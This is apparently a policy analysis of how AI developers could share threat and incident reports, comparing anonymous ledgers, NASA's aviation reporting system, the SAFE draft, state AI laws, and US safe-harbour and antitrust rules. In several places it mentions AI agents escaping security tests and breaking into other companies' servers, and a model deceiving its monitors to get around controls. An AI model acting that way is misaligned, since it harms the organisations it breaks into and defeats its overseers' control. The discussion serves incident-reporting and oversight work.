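| Proof that nobody has altered or deleted old reports | Yes. The server can send members a hash of its whole record every hour, and they can compare the hashes |
| The same rules and membership list for everyone | Yes, by the same comparison |
| Equal treatment under the access policies | Mostly. Auditors can check who received what, but only afterwards |
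| No single body that can unmask a contributor | Yes. Registrars in several countries can hold pieces of the opening key |
| Publication of a report that the operator dislikes | Partly. A signed receipt can prove that the operator suppressed a report but can't force it to publish |
| Continued service after a government seizes the server | Partly. Copies abroad can preserve the old reports, but members must agree on which copy to continue |

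The last two rows show the main reason to use a ledger. If the US government ordered the operator of a server in Virginia to remove every Indian member, the auditors could document the removal, but those members would still lose access. With a ledger, the computers outside the United States could keep accepting the Indian members' reports.

Even then, American members would have to obey their own government. If the order also prohibited them from sharing with Indian companies, the ledger would keep running, but the Indian members would receive no more reports from American members.

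A ledger also doesn't resolve the hardest disagreement. Members that can't agree on who should run a server still have to agree on who should be a registrar, what counts as a false report and when to unmask a company. A Chinese developer that distrusts an American server would presumably distrust an American registrar too. Threshold opening would help, but the members would need to agree on how many seats each country got.

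Some reports would also be useless or dangerous to share so widely. OpenAI banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had tried to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The wider effort also used Chinese models. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to cut off its own country's police, and a warning might reach them. American developers have used the Forum's channel to detect copying by Chinese competitors, and they wouldn't publish those reports to a network that included those competitors.

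Scams that target ordinary people are a more promising subject, because few governments want to protect the scammers. But companies willing to exchange reports about scams might also accept a server in a neutral country instead of a ledger, and the members that most need a ledger would probably be willing to share the least on it.

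## Confidential reporting to a neutral body: NASA's aviation system and the SAFE draft

Competitors that can agree on one neutral operator don't need a ledger to share reports. NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, has filled this role for American aviation since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots report their own mistakes to ASRS, and NASA's analysts remove the names and publish the lessons. In August 2026 a group of technology companies used ASRS as a model for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft scheme for reporting incidents involving AI systems. SAFE also promises confidentiality, but it leaves out the protection from penalties that gives pilots a reason to report.

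### Why pilots report to NASA

Airlines once had the same problem as AI developers. In October 1974, United Airlines had an incident that, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December. United had shared its findings only within the company.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a voluntary reporting programme the next spring. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so many would hesitate to report their own mistakes to it. The agency decided the programme would work much better if NASA received and analysed the reports, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the current rules.

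NASA can't punish pilots and doesn't compete with airlines. It also bars ASRS analysts from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time. Many are retired pilots, air traffic controllers or mechanics, so they can understand a technical report without help from the industry.

The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for the reports. A federal regulation also prohibits the FAA from using them to penalise anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

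### One report from start to finish

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes his own report in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. While he was flying in California, another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction to stay out of some restricted airspace. He thought he had permission to enter and briefly clipped a corner of it. Nobody was hurt, but the same misunderstanding could cause a collision on another day.

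A report like his goes through these steps:

1. The pilot describes the event on a form, usually online. An identification strip at the top contains the pilot's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they send a warning, without the pilot's name, to an organisation that can fix the problem.
3. An analyst may phone the pilot to clear up anything confusing. In this case, the analyst might ask exactly which words the pilot heard.
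4. The analysts delete everything that could identify the pilot or anyone else in the report, including indirect clues.
5. NASA stamps the identification strip with the date and returns it to the pilot. It doesn't keep a copy.
6. NASA puts the edited report in a public database, under a number that nobody can trace back to the pilot, and destroys the original.

NASA classifies every report it receives but selects only some for full analysis and publication. If a pilot and a controller report the same event, the analysts combine their accounts into one record. A clearing house for AI developers could do the same with reports about a phishing group. It would know whether three reports came from three companies or one, and could tell readers this without naming the companies.

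### A receipt that only the pilot has

Suppose the controller separately tells the FAA about the pilot's mistake. The FAA can investigate, because it didn't learn about the mistake from NASA, and it may conclude that the pilot broke the rules. But it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was accidental.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
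- The FAA hadn't found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot should have noticed it.

The stamped strip proves that the pilot met the deadline. Once NASA has returned it, only the pilot can show who wrote the report. In TRADE, the registrars have that power, and a member can't take it away from them.

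NASA doesn't extend this protection to accidents and crimes, and the form tells pilots not to report them. If analysts receive such a report anyway, they forward it with the name still attached. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them. These exceptions are sensible, because NASA's promise shouldn't shield a drug smuggler and accident investigators need to know who was flying.

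### Two million reports

By the end of 2023 ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports. It averaged about 400 a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, estimates 126,000 reports a year. Airlines forward about 107,100 of these, or 85%, from their own internal reporting systems, so their employees don't have to write the same account twice.

NASA pays a contractor about $3 million a year to process the reports, or roughly $24 each. The US government's AIS costs about four times as much to run.

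According to the FAA, there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management as of 2021. The FAA has an interest in reassuring pilots, but a leak that damaged someone's career would have been hard to keep quiet for 45 years. Returning the strips also limits the harm a breach could do, because an intruder would find names only on reports that analysts hadn't finished processing.

NASA had issued 7,436 safety alerts by the end of 2023, about one for every 278 reports. In one recent case, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots might not see clearly in bad weather. NASA couldn't order this change because ASRS has no authority to correct anything. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons from the reports, which typically gets more than 1.5 million reads a year, according to NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026).

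The reports are less useful for measuring how often something goes wrong. Each year several thousand concern aircraft that strayed from their assigned altitude. NASA warns that this could be more than half of all such cases or only a small fraction, because reporting is voluntary and some people know more about ASRS than others. The waiver probably skews the reports too, since a pilot who has broken a rule gains more from reporting than one who has noticed a badly lit runway. Counts of AI incidents would have the same problem, because the developer with the most reported near misses might have the least safe models or just the best monitoring.

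NASA also doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. This does little harm when a pilot complains about a painted "X", because the airport can check, but an unverified report could do much more harm if it persuaded an AI developer to ban 300 customers.

### What companies would report to SAFE

SAFE comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, formed in late July 2026 to develop open security tools for AI. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published the draft on 4 August and asked for comments (*Proposing the SAFE Working Group*, 2026). The proposal followed several incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) escaped from security tests. In one of them, OpenAI's models broke into servers at Hugging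 Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Members would have to report three kinds of event, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*:

- An AI system accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation.
- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation.

The SAFE draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". Suppose a developer tests an agent by having it attack a copy of a hospital's booking system, but a configuration error connects the agent to the real one. The developer would have to report the break-in even if everyone involved thought the hospital was simulated.

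Members would also report certain near misses. If the hospital's firewall had stopped the agent, the hospital might never have noticed, and the developer would have had little reason to tell anyone. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who expects near misses to be the most valuable reports. He says breaches already make headlines, but nobody publishes an agent's failed attempts. He also argues that existing systems for disclosing software flaws don't suit agents, because there may be no patch to issue when an agent uses access it shouldn't have.

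The developer would have to preserve the agent's prompts, a trace of its actions, and its calls to other software. It would also record the identities, permissions and credentials involved. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that this record would work like an aircraft's flight recorder. The recorder would be the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and can monitor everything the agent does.

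The draft sets a deadline for each step:

| Deadline | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the affected organisation |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on what it has fixed |

If the clock started when the developer discovered the break-in on a Monday, the developer would have to warn any exposed customers by Thursday and SAFE by Friday. The 30-day deadline for publication is looser. Cybersecurity Dive reported that publication would be "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a reluctant company could probably find a constraint that applied.

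SAFE would then look for failures that recur across incidents and recommend ways to prevent them. For example, if five companies had accidentally connected test agents to the internet, SAFE could publish a test that checks for an open connection before an agent starts.

### Who would run it, and who has joined

The Linux Foundation proposes independent governance for SAFE, with representatives from across the AI industry and no single company or sector controlling its findings. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers".

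Accascina objects that this leaves SAFE without an equivalent of NASA. NASA, which runs ASRS, is a public body that is neither the regulator nor an airline, whereas SAFE's drafters are companies that might have to report incidents. He wants public institutions such as the OECD to help define what counts as an incident, though he doesn't think they should see confidential reports or have a veto. He compares SAFE to ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names and addresses, which in his view took about 20 years to gain international legitimacy because its founders left that problem for later.

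He also thinks SAFE should publish its lessons by default, with only narrow, temporary exceptions. NASA similarly lets anyone read its newsletter and search its database. This is probably his most useful suggestion, because without it a small AI company outside the alliance could repeat a mistake that every member already knew how to avoid.

SAFE also has no safe harbour, so a company that reports the hospital break-in could still face a fine or a lawsuit. *Flight recorders without immunity*, a TinyFish company newsletter, objects that the hospital's lawyers could demand the records the developer had preserved for SAFE. Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy head of information security, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But companies that agree with the draft may still find it much harder to submit an embarrassing report.

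The alliance also lacks the companies with the most to report. It had more than 120 members when it published the draft, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum with those three, had contributed software to the alliance.

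In September 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments. There is no public sign that the alliance has adopted it since. That same month OpenAI announced its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by AI systems, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). If each large developer writes its own rules, outsiders may find it hard to compare the reports.

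### SAFE would collect the reports that NASA sends away

ASRS excludes accidents, so the Linux Foundation's announcement is mistaken in describing it as a system for analysing and responding to flight accidents. The flight recorder is also a poor comparison, since it mainly helps the NTSB investigate crashes, whereas ASRS analysts work from a written account and perhaps a phone call.

The mistake matters because SAFE's three main kinds of event look more like accidents than near misses. An agent that broke into a hospital's computers would have done real damage, and somebody might have committed a crime. SAFE would offer confidentiality for this kind of event, but NASA would forward an aviation report this serious with the name attached, and the reporter would get no waiver.

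| | ASRS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individual pilots, controllers and other workers | Companies and other organisations |
| Who receives the report | NASA | An exchange that doesn't exist yet |
| What they report | Mistakes, hazards and near misses | Break-ins, data breaches and certain near misses |
| Evidence | The reporter's account | Prompts, action traces, permissions and other records |
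| What becomes public | An account without names | A preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| Protection from penalties | A waiver, on four conditions | None |

Aviation uses separate systems to help the industry learn and to hold companies accountable, while SAFE would do both in one system. Wei and Heim (2025) draw this distinction in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examines incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. Few systems do both, because the two goals usually require different rules. For example, a pilot who expects a fine has a reason to withhold information from the investigator.

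SAFE is meant to be a learning system. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that it can work only as one, because disclosure rules encourage companies to share the minimum. But if a developer filing a confidential report knows that it may have to publish an account within a month, its lawyers will probably edit the report with that in mind.

SAFE could avoid this by splitting its work as aviation does. Near misses would go through a confidential channel that never named the company, and break-ins through a second channel, where the victim and the public could expect to learn who was responsible. Developers would have less to lose from reporting near misses, which would also be much more common than break-ins. Wei and Heim cite a healthcare estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm.

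### A company has more to fear than a pilot

Wei and Heim call ASRS the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that isn't a regulator, but doubt that it would work for AI. Their best evidence is the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), NASA's version of ASRS for railway workers. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies had joined it by 2022, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. NASA expects about 4,000 reports a year from C3RS, compared with 126,000 from ASRS. Having NASA as a trusted operator was therefore not enough to persuade most railway companies to take part.

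Wei and Heim give several reasons why AI developers might behave more like the railways. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share details of their models. Harm from AI can occur in almost any industry, so many more organisations would need to take part. Airline unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. Wei and Heim also worry that a close relationship between developers and their regulator could give developers too much influence over it.

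Their study excludes attacks on AI systems by outsiders, so it is less relevant to jailbreaks or stolen models. But it covers harm that AI systems cause to others. By their definitions, an agent that breaks into a hospital has caused a safety incident, while the SAFE draft treats the break-in as a security incident.

The biggest difference may be that NASA's reports come from individuals, even when an airline forwards them. Thousands of pilots could have misheard a controller in California, so deleting a name, a date and a flight number hides the author well. A report about an advanced AI agent that escaped from a test might fit only two or three companies. Under the SAFE draft, the hospital would already know which company was responsible, and the company might have to publish its own account within 30 days.

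A penalty waiver would also help a company less than it helps a pilot. A pilot in Accascina's position is mostly worried about the FAA, which can promise not to punish an honest mistake. An AI developer might also lose customers or face a lawsuit from the hospital, and a regulator can't protect it from either.

Pilots also have a reason to report a mistake because someone else may have seen it. Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, points out that controllers can watch aircraft on radar without anyone's help, while an AI oversight body would depend on evidence that companies volunteered. A developer whose agent probed a hospital's systems and failed to get in may be the only organisation that knows about the attempt, and it would gain nothing from a waiver if nobody else was going to find out.

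Companies can also look for loopholes in the rules. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. A SAFE member could similarly avoid the rule about agents that keep probing a target after the operator "suspects" a problem by saying that nobody suspected anything until the agent had finished.

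A closer copy of ASRS would take reports from employees. An engineer who left a test connected to the internet, like a pilot who misheard an instruction, could describe the mistake to a neutral body, which would publish the lesson without naming the engineer or the company. Employers could agree not to punish honest mistakes, and could forward internal reports as airlines do. Wei and Heim note that workers fear reprisals even when a system is anonymous, so some engineers would still stay silent. The published account might also reveal the company, but readers would find it hard to tell which of its thousands of employees had filed the report.

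### Keeping names for days or for years

A neutral body for AI developers could handle names much as NASA does. Suppose Developer A wants to report a romance scam without telling its rivals that the scammers used its model. It sends the report to the neutral body under its own name. The analysts check that A is a member, phone its security team with questions, and remove the details that point to A. They then publish the report, send A a stamped receipt and delete its name from their files.

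TRADE's registrars have to keep names so that they can trace an abuser later, which could make a break-in there much more damaging than one at the neutral body. Suppose A sends one report a month for two years, and the neutral body keeps A's name only for the 10 days it needs to process each report. Someone who broke into the neutral body's systems on a random day would have about a one in three chance of finding A's name, attached to a single report. If A had published the reports under one TRADE alias, an intruder could use the registrar's list to connect A to all 24.

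The drawback is that nobody can trace a false report once the neutral body has deleted the reporter's name. In the earlier example, Developer F published a report that falsely linked 300 of Developer B's customers to a scam. A neutral body could make this harder by asking F for evidence before publishing, while it still knew F's name. But if F invented convincing evidence and B discovered the lie two months later, F would escape punishment.

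NASA can accept this risk because pilots have little to gain from inventing mistakes. AI developers might gain more from lying about a rival, so their neutral body could keep names a little longer. For example, it could wait 30 days after publication and delete the name only if nobody had complained. That would give B a month to check its customers' records and object. If processing took 10 days, the body would hold one or two of A's reports under A's name at any time. It could publish the complaint rules in advance, so that A knew when the body might keep its name longer.

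The body would need to keep the names in an ordinary database, because it couldn't delete them from a blockchain. But members can't be certain that the operator has deleted every backup. They could hire an auditor to inspect the operator's systems, though the auditor might miss a copy.

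## The law: duties to report, protection for sharing, and antitrust

A court could order a neutral body to reveal a developer's name, even if the body had promised to keep it secret. Developers also have to report some incidents to governments under their own names. If they share information voluntarily, a user could sue over the disclosure, and an antitrust regulator could object to rivals exchanging information. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American companies, so US law matters most to them, but they must also follow EU rules for models they offer in Europe.

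### Incidents that developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". The law lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and this leads to a death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. Such a risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
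- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes a death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely but with a shorter deadline. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

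The EU's AI Act covers a broader range of incidents. Companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents, which include a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice does.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Confidentiality |
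|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in an emergency | Exempt from public-records requests, but the office can pass reports to other officials |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Modelled on California's |
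| EU, AI Act | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

Most threat reports describe harm well below these thresholds. The forty phishing accounts and the romance scam harmed people, but they didn't kill anyone or cause $1 billion in damage. Suppose an attacker uses a jailbreak to shut down a hospital's network, and one patient dies. California's law might not require a report, because nobody stole the model's weights, the model did what its user asked, and the harm was far below the catastrophic level. If the hospital were in France, a developer that had signed the EU code would have 10 days to report the death, or two days if the disruption was serious and irreversible.

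An anonymous report to other developers doesn't satisfy any of these laws. The developer has to send its report to particular officials, who need to know which model was involved and whom they can question. Say Developer A discovers on 1 March that its model has been deceiving its monitors in a way that meets California's definition. On 2 March it warns the other five developers under an alias. A still breaks the law if it hasn't reported the deception to the state's emergency office by 16 March. If the warning is on a blockchain, its date is permanent, so a prosecutor who learned that A wrote it could prove that A knew about the deception by 2 March.

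California's reporting duty is less of a concern for recipients, because it applies to incidents that involve a developer's own models. A rival that reads about a jailbreak and reproduces it in a test has found a flaw but hasn't had a critical safety incident.

The US government may eventually add its own rules. A presidential task force discussed national reporting standards for AI developers on 12 November 2026 but announced no mandate, according to Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026). A separate federal rule would require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline to finish that rule, which the White House has been reviewing since 1 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

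### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main US safe harbour for voluntary sharing, and it also led to the government's AIS service. It protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

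The think tank CNAS (2026) adds that information shared with agencies under the Act is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and that regulators can't use it against the company in their proceedings. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains that the Act also lets a company share a document with the government without losing the legal privilege that keeps its lawyers' advice confidential. The privilege rule doesn't cover sharing with rivals, so a developer should probably keep its lawyers' analysis out of anything it sends them.

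All of this depends on whether a report contains "cyber threat indicators" or "defensive measures". An indicator is information needed to describe or identify something like a software vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, or a trick that gets a legitimate user to let an attacker in. It must relate to a cybersecurity threat, meaning an unauthorised attempt to harm an information system or the data on it. Only violating a consumer service's terms of use doesn't count as a threat.

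This definition suits attacks on computers, but AI developers also ban people for many other things:

| Subject of the report | Is it likely to qualify? |
|---|---|
| Phishing emails that steal passwords | Yes, because they trick users into giving attackers access |
| An AI agent that broke into another company's servers | Yes, because it entered a system without authorisation |
| A jailbreak | Uncertain, because a safeguard against harmful answers may not be a "security control" |
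| Copying a model by collecting its answers | Uncertain, because the copier may only have broken the terms of use |
| A romance scam | No, unless the scammers also broke into accounts or devices |
| Requests for help with a biological weapon | No, because the target is people and not computers |

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat reports, is more optimistic. He told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need, but that the law would benefit from new ones for threats such as distillation attacks. He is probably right about distillation and jailbreaks, which a lawyer could argue fit the existing definitions, but it's much harder to see how a romance scam on Telegram could qualify.

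Before sharing a report that qualifies, a company must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. The Act also doesn't permit competitors to exchange customer lists or organise a boycott. A list of forty accounts that sent phishing emails is probably fine, but a list of everyone who paid through a certain reseller looks much more like a customer list. Private set intersection would reduce this risk, because neither developer would see the other's unmatched accounts.

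### A safe harbour with six days left

The 2015 Act is in force as of 5 December 2026, but it expires on 11 December. Congress has let it lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026. The February renewal extended the Act to 30 September. Public Law 119-103, approved on 2 September, moved the expiry date to 11 December, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

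It isn't entirely clear whether the law protects reports that companies shared during the gaps. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, from the law firm Wiley, describes the February renewal as retroactive to the original expiry in September 2025. But Bureaucracy Times, citing CISA's guidance, treats both gaps as periods without protection. A developer that shared something in October 2025 should probably ask its lawyers before relying on retroactive protection.

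Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the Act through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The House included such an extension in its defence bill in July. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has refused to support a long renewal unless it also stops officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech.

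If the Act expires, companies can still share reports, but its protections won't cover new activity. A program that releases reports automatically could therefore release them without protection. Suppose a contributor publishes a report on 1 December with a policy that admits any AI developer. A smart contract could give a new reader access on 12 December, a day after the safe harbour expired, unless its code included a way to pause it.

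The lapses don't seem to have stopped established networks from sharing. Daniel said he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, but that the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or expanding what they share. That risk matters more for AI developers than for banks, because banks have shared threat reports for decades and many AI developers haven't begun.

### Why antitrust law covers information exchange

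US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information can be part of such an agreement, because companies that know each other's prices, costs and plans can keep prices high without meeting to fix them. The government can take a company that breaks the law to court, and private parties can sue it for three times the damage it caused.

A description of a jailbreak contains no prices, so it creates little antitrust risk by itself. A warning that an unreleased model can carry out cyberattacks is more sensitive, because rivals learn from it what a competitor is about to sell. The greatest risk comes when developers agree on how to respond. If Developer A warns the others about a reseller in Jakarta and each decides independently whether to ban the reseller's customers, they have only exchanged information. If all six agree to ban them, the reseller could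 accuse the developers of a boycott.

Agreeing to delay a dangerous model could carry more antitrust risk. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that courts might treat this as an agreement to restrict output, which can be illegal "per se", meaning that the companies can't defend it by showing that it did more good than harm. Even under the more flexible "rule of reason", where courts weigh harm to competition against benefits to competition, they have not been receptive to arguments about public safety.

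In 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published general guidelines for companies on working with competitors, but withdrew them in late 2024. The agencies have since asked for public comments on a replacement, and RAND, a research organisation, was among those that urged them to address AI security. According to Just Security, they had not yet issued any such guidance.

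### Is antitrust a real obstacle?

Just Security's article argues that fear of antitrust law is a central reason AI developers don't cooperate more on safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all suggested that it is a barrier. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

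Legal review can also delay sharing. An engineer who finds a flaw in the morning may want to call a colleague at another company that afternoon. Antitrust questions depend heavily on the facts of each case, so a lawyer may need days to answer, and the engineer may give up. The FTC and the Justice Department can review a plan in advance, but they often take months. A small startup may have no lawyer who can do this work.

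The Internet Governance Project calls the antitrust obstacle a myth, and the history of cybersecurity gives this view some support. In 2014 the two agencies said that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". That year the Justice Department also told the company behind TruSTAR, a planned platform for sharing attack data, that it did not intend to challenge the plan. Even Just Security's article presumes that existing law allows some sharing about AI security risks, and concedes that the 2015 Act may have changed little about what antitrust law permitted.

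The two sides are partly talking about different things. The law probably allows developers to exchange most threat reports, and the Forum's members already do. The legal risk is greater when they coordinate a response. Just Security's article overstates the case when it says that US companies "are not collaborating with each other" to stop distillation, because Bloomberg reported in April that three of them were sharing information to detect it. But that sharing fits Meserole's distinction between identifying copiers and countering them.

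The evidence that antitrust fears prevent sharing is also rather weak. Much of it consists of statements by companies that would benefit from an exemption, and off-the-record remarks by their employees. The Just Security article recommends a bill that its writers contributed to, and they also helped to develop a legislative proposal. Still, lawyers can stop a company from sharing even if they are wrong about the law, and a statement from the agencies wouldn't prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law.

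The bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, has sponsors from both parties, who introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would protect companies that share information, help each other or coordinate delays to address six kinds of risk:

- theft or weaponisation of AI, including distillation, by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, if it seriously threatens national security
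- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- certain serious risks to critical infrastructure
- substantial loss of the ability to oversee AI or turn it off
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the other risks
- weaknesses that let someone gain unauthorised access, if this creates one of the other risks or one of the four countries directs it

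A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address one of these risks. It would also need internal controls on how it used the information and have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. The bill would help with jailbreaks that lead to serious attacks, but not with an ordinary romance scam. It would also do little to protect a contributor that wanted to remain anonymous, because a company can't prove its good faith in court without admitting that it sent the report.

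### Would anonymity reduce the antitrust risk?

Antitrust agencies once viewed information sharing between companies somewhat more favorably if it was anonymous. In 1996 they described a "safety zone" in which hospitals and other health-care providers could exchange surveys of prices and costs. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than 25% of it, so that readers couldn't tell who had supplied what.

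Six AI developers would struggle to meet these conditions. Suppose they want to publish the number of accounts they banned for fraud:

| Developer | Accounts banned | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 50% |
| B | 200 | 20% |
| C | 100 | 10% |
| D | 100 | 10% |
| E | 60 | 6% |
| F | 40 | 4% |

A's share is too large. If the developers exclude A, five contributors remain and the total falls to 500, but B's share rises to 40%. Excluding B as well would leave four contributors. The developers would need more members or more evenly sized shares.

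A single threat report would do even worse, because one contributor supplies 100% of it. Waiting three months would also make most reports useless.

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the safety zone in 2023. Doha Mekki, then a senior antitrust official, argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms had made old data more valuable to competitors. Similar tools can help identify a contributor, so a regulator might not accept that removing a company's name makes its data anonymous.

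However, the safety zone covered prices and costs, and threat reports shouldn't contain either. Under antitrust law, a report's contents and the recipients' response probably matter more than whether the recipients know who wrote it. For example, six companies that agreed to boycott a reseller would have the same antitrust problem even if they used aliases.

Rivals who use false names in a private channel could look suspicious to an antitrust investigator, even if their exchange is innocent. Good records would help the developers show that they discussed jailbreaks and not prices. A blockchain would provide a record that no single member could have edited, but an independent administrator's ordinary log would probably satisfy most investigators.

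### What a court could obtain

The same records could reveal a contributor's identity. Suppose Developer F submits a false report, Developer B bans one of its 300 customers because of it, and the customer loses his business. He sues B in a US federal court and wants to know who wrote the report. He can subpoena the registrars for any relevant documents they control, even though he isn't suing them. Prosecutors and grand juries have similar powers.

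The registrars could ask the court to reject the subpoena, or to let only the customer's lawyers see the name. Many US courts won't unmask an anonymous online critic until the person suing has notified the critic and shown that the case has some merit. F might ask for the same treatment, although US law generally gives commercial speech less protection. A network's rule that five of seven registrars must agree wouldn't bind the court.

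Splitting the opening key between countries would make this harder. If only three of the seven registrars were in the United States, a US court couldn't obtain five pieces from them and would probably need help from courts elsewhere. But the customer may have an easier route, because the network has only six developers and his lawyers could question each of them under oath about whether it wrote the report. F would have to answer truthfully, and cryptography wouldn't protect it from that.

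The protections for reports to governments wouldn't necessarily help either. An exemption from public-records requests lets an agency refuse a journalist's request for a report, but subpoenas follow different rules.

A permanent access log creates a further risk for developers that read warnings. Suppose Developer C reads a warning about a jailbreak on 3 May and does nothing, and on 24 May an attacker uses the same jailbreak against a hospital. The hospital's lawyers could use the log to show that C had known about the jailbreak for three weeks. On a blockchain, they could get the log from any organisation with a copy, then ask the registrars which company had used the key. C's lawyers might anticipate this and tell its engineers to read fewer warnings, which would defeat the purpose of the network.

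This seems a good reason to keep access logs only for a limited time. A neutral body that routinely deletes names after 30 days cannot hand over older ones. However, it would have to stop deleting relevant records once it expected a lawsuit, and a court can order an organisation to keep data it would normally delete. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case involving the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that its users had deleted. The requirement to keep new ones ended that September.

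### Gold Eagle, the federal clearing house

The US government has opened one new channel for AI developers since June 2026. An executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearing house with other agencies, the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the clearing house handles only software vulnerabilities. It coordinates the search for them, checks that they are real, and helps to distribute patches.

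The White House launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late. By then it was already taking in and checking vulnerabilities, and its administrators were building a way to distribute them without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. CISA helps run it, although the agency has been absent from public discussions about the separate AI task force, as Geller reported.

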